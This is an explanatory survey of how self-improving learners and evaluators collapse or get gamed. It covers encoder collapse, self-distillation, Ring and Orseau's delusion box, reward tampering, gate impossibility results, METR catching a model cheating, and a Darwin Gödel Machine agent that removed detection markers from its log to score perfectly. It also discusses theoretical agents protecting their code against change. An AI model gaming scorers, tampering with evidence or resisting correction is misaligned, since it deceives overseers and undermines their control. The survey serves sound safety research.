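Kumar and colleagues also prove that a rate of zero is never best by this measure while the candidates are on a slope. Over very small steps, the slope is nearly straight, so improvements and losses are equally likely and average to zero at any such step size. But the best of ten offspring is expected to improve by about 1.54 times the typical change, so doubling a tiny step doubles the expected gain.

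The proof does not cover a candidate exactly at a local peak, because there is no slope there. Large steps then do better than small ones only if they succeed often enough for the size of the group. In the example, the group needs at least 14 candidates. Larger groups leave fewer rates to compare, however, so the choice of group size is a compromise. Kumar and colleagues found that the square root of the population size was a reasonable number of groups, which for 100 candidates means ten groups of ten.

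On standard mathematical functions with up to 1,000 variables, the method beat nearly all the practical alternatives. Its rates were also close to those chosen by an impractical method that repeatedly ran the search 100 generations ahead to find the best rate. Scoring the rates by the average change they produced made the results worse, as did keeping the initial set of rates fixed.

An older rule did better than the group method at evolving networks to classify images. The rule doubles the mutation rate when more than a fifth of mutations are beneficial and halves it otherwise. The group method also failed at a task in which a car has to climb a hill, presumably because nearly all the candidates received the same reward, so the best change in a group was usually no more informative than the average.

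In this design, the mutation rate can change, but the rule for evaluating it must stay fixed, as must the setting that limits how much a rate can change in one generation. If candidates could set how their own rates were evaluated, those that used the average would have the same short-term advantage as before.

### Searches that keep variety

Novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, deals with local peaks by ignoring the objective. It scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of other candidates and of earlier ones in an archive. In their best-known experiment, from 2011, simulated robots had to get through a maze. An ordinary search rewarded robots for ending up close to the exit, which drew them into dead ends. Novelty search rewarded them for ending up somewhere new, so reaching a dead end earned less once several robots had been there. On the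 harder maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, and the ordinary search in only 3.

Novelty search works less well when there are many ways to be different and few of them are useful. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of their maze, robots could keep finding new places outside it, and novelty search rarely found the exit. The method also needs a description of behaviour that the learner cannot change. A robot that could add a random number to its recorded position would seem new every time without moving.

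MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps both variety and an objective. It divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate for each cell. A slow-walking robot that uses all its legs does not compete with a fast one that uses only some of them, so the search can keep it, and it may later lead to something better.

The same year, Cully and colleagues used the method to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They described each gait by the fraction of time each leg touched the ground, with five possible levels per leg. This gave 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them in simulation. When the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried some of the stored gaits and in less than two minutes found one that worked.

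The number of cells limits the method, since twelve legs described in the same way would need about 244 million. The designers also have to choose features that matter. An archive sorted by the robot's colour would preserve variety but would not help the robot walk with a broken leg.

An archive of this kind protects good candidates from a search that has become too cautious, and some self-rewriting coding agents use one for that reason. It does not protect the scores, so a candidate that can forge its score can also take over its cell.

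### A network that predicts its own output

The other well-understood collapse occurs in encoders, networks that turn an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers, called a representation. Designers can train an encoder without labels by taking two crops of the same photograph and rewarding it for giving them similar representations. They hope it will learn what the crops have in common, such as the dog in both. But the encoder can also match them perfectly by giving every photograph the same representation. This is called representational collapse, and it is the counterpart of adopting a constant evaluator.

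*No Gaussian Required* (2026) describes the same problem in learned world models. If a robot's encoder represents every situation identically, the robot can predict the next representation perfectly, but the prediction is useless for planning.

A simple encoder shows how this happens. It multiplies its input x by a single number w, so f(x) = wx. Suppose two views of the same object have the values 1 and 1.2. The outputs are w and 1.2w, and the loss is the square of their difference, 0.04w². The loss is lowest when w is 0, so the encoder outputs 0 for every input.

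The designers could instead freeze a copy of the encoder, use its outputs as targets, and renew the copy after each round. If the copy multiplies by v, and the encoder's output for each view has to match the copy's output for the other view, the loss is

(w − 1.2v)² + (1.2w − v)²

The best choice is w = 2.4v/2.44, or about 0.984v. The encoder never gains by changing its target during a round, but w still shrinks by about 1.6% each round. If w starts at 1, it falls to about 0.19 after 100 rounds and below 0.01 after 279. Holding the target constant during each update is therefore not enough to keep w from shrinking toward zero.

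### What the repairs add

A predictor is a small extra component that transforms the encoder's output before it is compared with the target. Suppose it multiplies the output by p. The best value of p × w is still 0.984v, but p can now supply the factor of 0.984, so w can stay equal to v. The encoder no longer has to shrink to allow for the difference between the two views, provided the predictor learns to allow for it first.

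A slowly moving target moves part of the way towards the encoder after each round. If it moves 1% of the way, it shrinks by about 0.016% per round, compared with 1.6% for a target that copies the encoder completely each round. It therefore takes about 4,200 rounds to lose half its size, instead of 42. The target still collapses, but about a hundred times more slowly, which may be enough for training to finish first.

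A variance constraint penalises the encoder if its outputs vary too little across inputs. If w = 1 gives the desired spread, adding a penalty of (w − 1)² to the original loss of 0.04w² moves the minimum from w = 0 to about w = 0.96. The total loss is about 0.04 at the new minimum and 1 at w = 0.

| Method, starting from w = 1 | What happens to w | Can it settle at 0? |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | Falls to 0 | Yes |
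| Frozen copy, renewed every round | Shrinks by 1.6% a round | Yes |
| Slowly moving target | Shrinks by 0.016% a round | Yes |
| Frozen copy, renewed every round, and a trained predictor | Can stay at 1 | Yes, if it starts there |
| Copy frozen for good | Stays at 0.984 | No |
| Variance constraint | Settles at about 0.96 | No |

The permanently frozen copy prevents the collapse, but the encoder can learn little beyond what that copy contained. The variance constraint changes which solution is best, so it needs no frozen copy. The predictor and the slow target do not remove the collapsed solution, but they make it harder to reach.

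### From SimSiam to LeJEPA

Real encoders are much more complicated, but the repairs have broadly similar effects. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained an image encoder called SimSiam with a predictor and a "stop-gradient", which holds the target constant during each update. The target still changes between updates because it comes from the current encoder. To measure what the encoder had learned, they froze it and trained a simple classifier to sort its representations into 1,000 categories.

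| Version of SimSiam | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictor and stop-gradient | 67.7% |
| Without the stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| Without the predictor | 0.1% |

Without the stop-gradient, the network quickly reached the lowest possible loss by giving every image the same output, and its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing. Removing only the predictor had a similar result, for a reason that also applies to the simple encoder. When both views have to match each other and the target changes after every small step, a stop-gradient halves the size of each update but doesn't change its direction, so the network still collapses, only more slowly.

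Chen and He also tested how often the target needed to change. Holding it constant for 10 or 100 steps gave slightly better results than renewing it after every step, and holding it for a whole pass through the data also worked. An earlier method, BYOL, had used a slowly moving target, which its developers thought prevented collapse. SimSiam worked without one. In Chen and He's comparison, though, BYOL was more accurate after long training, at 74.3% against 71.3%.

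Chen and He suggest that the predictor learns the average representation of an image's different views. To test this, they removed the predictor and used a running average of each image's representations as the target. The network reached 55.0% accuracy, which supports their hypothesis. But they acknowledge that the hypothesis does not explain why the network avoids collapse. They suspect that training starts far from a constant output and has difficulty reaching one.

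A fix that depends on the course of training can fail when that course changes. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) found that small networks trained on large datasets were likely to collapse even with a stop-gradient and a predictor. Giving them the data in stages prevented the collapse and restored up to 18 percentage points of accuracy.

More recently, *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) tries to remove the collapsed solution from the objective by constraining the distribution of the encoder's outputs. The method projects the outputs onto many random directions and penalises the encoder unless they form a standard bell curve along each one. A constant output is therefore penalised in every direction. The method needs no stop-gradient, predictor or separate target network, and it reached 79% accuracy on the same 1,000 categories with a much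 larger network than SimSiam's. A slowly averaged target still helped some networks slightly, but they did not need it to avoid collapse.

This constraint is stricter than one on variance alone. Suppose an encoder outputs +1 for bright photographs and −1 for dark ones, in equal numbers. Its outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which could satisfy a variance constraint even though they distinguish only bright from dark. The stricter constraint would reject them because they do not form a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun warn that checking any limited set of averages, such as the mean and variance, still allows shortcuts.

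Their training loss is also a better guide to accuracy. In SimSiam, the collapsed network had the lowest loss. In LeJEPA, networks with lower loss generally had higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85%. Designers can therefore use the loss to compare networks without labels, which would be a serious mistake if a constant output could minimize it.

LeWorldModel (2026) applies the constraint to world models. According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), it was the first model of its type to train stably from raw pixels with only this constraint to prevent collapse. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) notes that some other world models avoid collapse by freezing a pretrained encoder, but that this limits what they can represent. Its own method applies the constraint to several smaller parts of the representation.

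*No Gaussian Required* objects that the constraint imposes the same bell-shaped distribution on every environment, whether or not it fits. The paper proposes training the encoder to identify which action led from one situation to the next. With four equally likely actions, a constant encoder can identify the right one only 25% of the time, so it no longer gets a perfect score.

An encoder can avoid producing a constant output and still learn a useless representation. *dIon* (2026), which describes an encoder for chemical measurements, makes this point about its own training. The training forces the outputs to spread across many categories while keeping each assignment fairly definite. An encoder could meet both requirements by sorting the measurements by some irrelevant property. Ding's voting networks had failed in a similar way.

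### Teachers that follow their students

Language models can also learn from their own output through self-distillation, in which a "teacher" version of a model guides a "student" version. The teacher often sees extra information, such as a worked solution. If the two versions are the same network, every update to the student also changes the teacher.

In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher sees a solution that the model's own attempts agree on. When the teacher changed along with the student, training collapsed within five steps, with the loss at exactly zero and every response running to the maximum length without giving an answer. Training with a frozen teacher did not collapse.

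The teacher does not always have to stay frozen. *Vision-OPD* (2026) trains models to notice fine details in images. With a teacher that changed at every step, accuracy fell almost to zero. Scores averaged 79.40 with a permanently frozen teacher and 79.68 with one that slowly followed the student, a difference too small to show that either is better. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) also found that both kinds of teacher stabilised training, but the slowly moving one gave better final results.

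A permanently frozen teacher sometimes leads to clearly worse results. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared four teachers for the same model. On familiar kinds of problem, the model scored 76.3 with a frozen teacher, 82.1 with a slowly moving one, 81.9 with one replaced every 125 updates, and 82.7 with one that changed at every step. The teacher that changed at every step did not collapse here, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show why it was safe in this case.

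These results support a weaker requirement than keeping the evaluator permanently fixed. The target can improve between updates or follow the student with a lag, as long as the student cannot move it too quickly. The designers still have to control how fast it follows. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training was stable when the teacher moved up to 5% of the way towards the student after each update, but collapsed at much higher rates. A student that could set this rate itself might therefore raise it enough to make training collapse.

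A slow teacher also offers little protection against gradual drift. *TRACER* (2026) shows that once the student settles, the teacher catches up with it and stops pulling it back. A teacher that closes 1% of the remaining gap at each step will have closed 63% of the original gap after 100 steps and nearly all of it after 1,000. If the student has settled on a mistake, the teacher will by then make the same mistake.

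## Can a fixed evaluator withstand a stronger search?

Permanently freezing an evaluator stops the learner from gradually changing it, as a student can change a teacher that slowly updates toward it. But the learner may still control the evaluator's inputs, or search until it finds something the evaluator overrates. A stronger search makes both more likely, so protection that works for a weak learner may fail for a capable one.

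### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents that cannot change their utility functions but can change their own observations. They place a hypothetical device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The world returns an observation, and the box runs the program on it before the agent sees the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything, including a perfect score.

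Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI, which want different things.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1, even if it is unsure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because a world without a box might give full reward. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 71% when r is 0.6 and 91% when r is 0.9.

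The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. Suppose the goal takes ten steps to reach honestly, but three forged observations would look the same as success. If the box has probability P of producing those observations, using it is worth at least P/8, while reaching the goal honestly is worth 1/1,024. The agent will therefore use the box if P is above 1/128, or about 0.8%.

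The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show a simple repeating sequence and stops making mistakes. An encoder that gives every photograph the same representation reaches a similar solution.

The knowledge-seeking agent acts to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. Observations that it writes itself using the box reveal nothing about the real world, so it keeps observing the real world rather than using the box constantly. It is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended.

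Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent is not much help to designers who want something other than knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot would study a forest without deluding itself, but it would have no particular reason to plant trees. The argument also covers only a version of the agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning version to behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

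They add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent the use of the box. If its utility depends on the reward it observes, it could correctly prove that using the box is worthwhile.

A deluded agent can still act to protect itself. In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because only losing its code could interrupt its reward. The reward-seeking agent can forge its reward and still watch its other observations for danger. The prediction-seeking agent has to forge everything it predicts, so it can't see threats. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

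### Two kinds of tampering

The delusion box leaves the utility function intact but corrupts its inputs, as Eurisko's H59 did when it forged discovery credits. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this from tampering with the reward function. An agent tampers with its reward function if it improperly influences the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the function's inputs if it distorts the information the function receives about the world. For example, a self-driving car would tamper with the inputs if it stopped driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived.

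The paper illustrates both with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between +1 and −1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. In another version, the reward depends on a view of four nearby squares, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area.

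The two problems need different remedies.

| Remedy | Kind of tampering | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by the present reward function | Function | The function scores only the state of the world, and affects the world only through the agent's actions |
| Learn the reward function from feedback that the agent has no reason to distort | Function | A sound model of what the feedback means, or of what it would have been without the agent's influence |
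| Score the whole history of actions and observations | Input | The history reveals whether the agent did the task, and designers can write a function that recognises this |
| Score the agent's beliefs about the world | Input | The function reads those beliefs correctly, and observations sometimes reveal progress |

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents use the remedy of judging by the present reward function, but the later paper distinguishes two versions of it. Suppose the grid agent starts with a function that mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user will correct it if they meet. Both versions leave the tiles alone. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its behaviour avoids the user, while an agent designed to plan as if its present function will always guide it has no reason to do so. The second agent accepts correction but does nothing to protect its reward function from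 accidents.

The first version also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction. Both versions fail if other people can read the function, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

An agent can instead treat the correct reward function as unknown and people's feedback as evidence about it. It then gains nothing from false feedback, but its designers have to specify how feedback relates to what people want. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. Alternatively, the agent can estimate what feedback it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimise the resulting reward function. Either agent may still seek more information than people want to give, and the paper mentions forceful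 interrogation as a possible result.

None of this prevents input tampering, since the fake diamonds already score well under the current reward function. Scoring the agent's whole history could prevent it in principle. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably does the task, a function that rewards only that sequence gives the agent nothing to gain from fakes. But designers who knew the sequence could program it directly, without a learner.

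Scoring the agent's beliefs, an idea that goes back to Hibbard, is more practical. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can still predict that the goal area will look empty once it removes the picture, so a function that scores its beliefs gives it no credit. This works only if the agent's model of the world keeps track of the real diamonds. If nothing the agent could observe depended on them, training the model to predict observations would not reward it for tracking them. The function must also keep reading the beliefs correctly as the model learns, which is the difficulty readers raised about LeCun's immutable cost.

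Remedies for input tampering are not enough on their own, because a reward function cannot penalise anything after the agent has replaced it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends combining them with remedies for function tampering. Like Menezes, it also argues that isolating or encrypting the reward process is unlikely to work indefinitely. Removing the agent's motive to tamper should work at any level of capability, provided the assumptions hold. However, an agent can also exploit loopholes in a reward function, like those in the rules of Traveller, without tampering with anything.

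### Why no gate is always right

Suppose that designers prevent both kinds of tampering and use an automatic gate to check each proposed update. Moser and colleagues ask whether the gate could judge every candidate correctly. They use a simple true score, which is 1 if a program eventually stops and outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. The gate is "total computable", meaning that it is a program that always reaches a decision. They prove that if candidates can depend on the gate's decision, any such gate must accept some candidate that is not an improvement or reject one that is.

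The proof constructs a candidate that defeats the gate. Let the current program output 0, so that its score is 0. The candidate, Q, runs the gate on itself and then responds to the decision:

- If the gate accepts Q, then Q outputs 0. It is no better than the current program, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
- If the gate rejects Q, then Q outputs 1. It is better than the current program, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

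Q can refer to itself because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use a description of its own code. Q always halts because the gate always returns a decision.

Moser and colleagues show that it is also impossible in general to find one improvement in a list of proposals, though this might be an easier task than classifying all of them. The list can contain one candidate that outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if it does not, followed by endless copies of the current program. The search either selects a candidate that is no better than the current program or misses the only improvement.

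Randomness does not help either. If a gate used coin flips and was wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate, another program could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more common decision. That program would be an always-correct gate, which cannot exist.

The theorem is a limited objection to a fixed gate because it concerns the worst case and does not show how often a gate will fail on ordinary candidates. Moser and colleagues say that its methods are classical, and that for a single gate it comes close to restating Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding what programs do. A designer can also choose which kind of mistake a gate makes. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and a gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine's, accepts only good updates if its proof system is sound. Such a gate must miss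 infinitely many improvements, but a designer who mainly fears a degenerate optimum may accept that.

### Guarantees about a bounded score

The guarantees return if the designers limit the number of candidates, the time spent generating each one, and the time each one can run. The gate can then run every candidate up to the time limit and choose only one that has a better bounded score than the current program. If the list contains such a candidate, the gate will find one.

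The self-referential candidate no longer works because it runs out of time. If the gate tests up to 50 candidates for up to 1,000 steps each, the whole check takes longer than 1,000 steps. A candidate that tried to run the gate inside itself would therefore exceed its own limit and score 0.

This guarantee applies only to the bounded score. Moser and colleagues show how far the true score can fall while the bounded one rises. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. The gate records the new success but not the failure, because the program had never solved the failed task within the time limit.

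| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The harm comes from repeatedly accepting improvements in a proxy, a measure that only partly tracks the true aim. It occurs even though the gate applies its own measure correctly and no candidate is deceptive. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues showing that acceptance scores can also rise in practice while correctness by an outside measure falls.

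### Evidence from current models

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The result depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which it caught the model cheating (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
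|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the estimates robust. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model sometimes tried to game a scorer that others had set and that it was not supposed to influence.

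METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. It could correct for the cheating only because it had detected it, and the automatic score alone would have given the highest figure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR assessment published in November, describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

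It is less clear that stronger models generally cheat more. METR points out that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models. It does report a closer comparison within one model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on a test of cheating with tools, and a version with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This suggests that training a model harder against a score can make it more likely to look for loopholes, but one pair of models is not much evidence.

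*DarwinX* (2026) shows, however, that a search against a fixed scorer does not have to produce widespread gaming. The paper describes an evolutionary search over agent harnesses, which are the prompts, skills and control code around a language model. The developers reviewed 370 successful runs, flagged two and confirmed one of them as a shortcut. They attributed the shortcut to the agent in that single trial and found no cheating built into the evolved harness. The developers did this review themselves, and it may have missed some cheating.

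### Hidden tests and additional judges

One response to these problems is to hide the tests. The proof by Moser and colleagues constructs the troublesome candidate from the gate's code, so a learner without that code cannot construct it the same way. Such a candidate still exists, though, and the learner may gradually work out what the gate accepts from its decisions, from a reviewer's comments, or by querying the gate directly. Hidden tests therefore work best when they give the learner little feedback, but this also makes them less useful for learning.

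Designers can add other evaluators with different weaknesses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several safeguards used in training a coding model. The developers tested each submission in a separate environment so that changes to the model's workspace could not carry over into the grader. They also removed material that could reveal the reference solution. Another model then examined the submissions that passed, and those it classified as successful hacks received no reward.

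Other judges looked for faults in the tasks. When every attempt at a task failed, they checked whether the task was really difficult, the instructions were unclear, or the grader was broken. They also checked whether the hidden tests required anything the instructions did not justify, because a hidden test can reject honest work as well as catch cheating.

As in Demski's proposal, additional judges help only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 5% of hacks independently, 0.25% of hacks get past both, but if they miss the same hacks, 5% do. Copies of one language model may be closer to the second case. The theorem also applies to combined evaluators, because two automatic gates and a rule for combining them amount to one larger gate. It covers only fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a person's judgement, but people can overlook things or be misled.

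### A protected reference for changing evaluators

A fixed evaluator gradually becomes outdated as the learner finds new ways to fail. Designers may therefore want to improve the evaluator during training, but they then need to know whether a higher score reflects a better learner or a more lenient evaluator. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends scoring saved versions of the learner with different versions of the evaluator under the same test conditions. For example, the scores might be:

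| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old learner | 60 | 75 |
| New learner | 62 | 80 |

The reported score rises from 60 to 80, but the new evaluator would have given the old learner 75, so most of the gain comes from the change of evaluator. The learner improved by only 5 points on the new evaluator and 2 on the old one. This comparison works only if the learner cannot alter the saved versions or the old evaluator.

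It still does not show which evaluator is better. To determine that, designers need a reference outside both evaluators, such as the labelled cases that Iacob and colleagues use to decide whether a new evaluator replaces the old one. If sampling error can move each measured score by at most 2 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the old evaluator on the full set. With fresh errors each time, ten replacements could lose 40 points in the worst case. Scoring the evaluators on the full set removes this problem.

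A larger danger is that the reference does not test for something important. Iacob and colleagues found that one AI reviewer of scientific papers, developed by a method they compared with their own, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. In their own system, they collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers both for rejecting those papers and for matching human decisions. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but it agreed with 80% of the human decisions, fewer than the more lenient reviewer did.

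The correction therefore made the reviewer score worse against the original reference. It was an improvement only if the earlier reviewers had been wrong to accept those papers, and the researchers had to judge that themselves. A protected reference limits how far an evaluator can drift, but someone outside the loop still has to notice what the reference leaves out.

Letting the evaluator and learner adapt to each other does not remove this need. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two may settle into a new, less visible form of reward hacking. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) adds a fixed ranking of answers to the evaluator's training and proves that this addition limits a certain kind of error. The proof assumes that agreeing more closely with the ranking reduces whatever error the rest of the training leaves, which may not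 hold for unfamiliar failures.

The reference can also be an earlier version of the learner. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) trains an agent partly on how often its answers agree with the majority answer of a frozen copy, and updates that copy between rounds. Successive versions within a round therefore share a standard, but the paper does not claim that the copy remains informative on every task.

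Models do not yet seem able to supply good references by themselves. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November assessment, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### Limits on the search

Designers can also reduce how hard the learner searches. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is useless but passes the gate. With the same gate, a search that tests 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding such a candidate, one that tests 10,000 has a 63% chance, and one that tests 50,000 has more than a 99% chance. A learner that can predict what the gate overrates will need fewer attempts to find one.

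Limiting the number of candidates reduces this risk, but it also reduces the chance of finding real improvements. Moser and colleagues also recommend other limits, including restricting the kinds of changes a learner may propose and testing those changes in isolation. Restricting the kinds of changes may slow progress less than shrinking the search, if it mainly excludes changes that would give the learner access to its grader.

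None of these limits prevents the gradual decline in the ten-task example, which needs only five small updates. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing the learner with a longer time limit. After the fifth update, such a test would show that the learner solves only five tasks, while a saved copy of the original still solves ten. They do not establish how quickly the true score could fall if the learner adapted to the schedule of longer tests. A learner that recognised those tests might solve all ten tasks during each one and only five the rest of the time.

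## What self-rewriting coding agents keep fixed, and what that costs

Restricting what a learner can change may block improvements as well as shortcuts. With self-rewriting coding agents, researchers can estimate how much improvement is lost by freezing one part of an agent, repeating the run and comparing the scores.

An early example is STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman et al., 2024), which started with a program that used a language model to improve other programs. STOP then used this program to improve itself, without changing the language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) points out that such a system can succeed at the tasks used to score it without being good at improving itself. The paper's system therefore works on coding tasks, since rewriting its own code is also a coding task.

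### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine produces a growing family of coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a surrounding harness, or scaffold. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Every agent in the archive has some chance of selection.
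2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's. Otherwise the system discards it.

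The last check matters because agents often broke themselves. On one benchmark, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code.

An agent could rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model, the benchmark, the scoring, or the rules for keeping agents in the archive and choosing parents. The researchers fixed the search rules to save computing time, since letting them evolve might have taken exponentially more. They also mention the idea of an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest.

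### What the archive and self-modification added

The system ran for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains shorter tasks in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent did about equally well on both sets of Polyglot tasks, so the smaller gain on the full set probably means the search partly selected for luck or for skill at those 50 tasks.

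The researchers then repeated the search with parts removed or simplified.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each agent replaces the last | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every modification, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when agents modified themselves. Fixing the modifier therefore reduced the improvement by about 40%, while removing the archive eliminated nearly all of it. The archive, whose rules the agents could not change, was the most valuable component in these runs.

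An archive helps because a useful change can lower the score at first. In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the agents from iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but later changes more than made up for the losses. A search that always built on the best agent would probably have abandoned that line.

The evidence comes from few runs because one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the reduced versions vary as little between runs, the differences on Polyglot are too large to be due to chance.

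The gains also carried over to tasks outside the search, so the agents had learned more than the peculiarities of one benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake command and result without running anything. In one case it wrote that all the tests had passed, although it had not run any.

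To detect imitated tool use, the scaffold put markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the scorer counted that text as imitation. Agents could score up to 2 points.

One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers the scorer used to detect the fault from the log, although its instructions prohibited this. The model still had the fault.

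The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they found this kind of cheating more often when they left the functions visible. But the agents could still edit the code that produced the evidence used for scoring. Eurisko's H59 had exploited the same weakness. Protecting the log would have restricted the agents little here, since an agent does not need to edit it to use tools properly.

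### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed prompt to request improvements. The prompt gave a model the agent's code, a log of one task and the private tests for that task, with instructions to suggest a way to improve the agent's coding ability. It worked well for coding but made little sense for anything else. Getting better at writing poetry also does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

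In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit the procedure that produces its modifications. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

The researchers tested the system on two tasks other than coding. In one, an agent predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In the other, it designed a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test scores from five runs.

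| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The fixed prompt greatly reduced performance outside coding, but people could recover most of the loss by rewriting it. Hyperagents and the version adapted by hand did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The main advantage of an editable procedure may therefore be that nobody has to adapt it to each new task.

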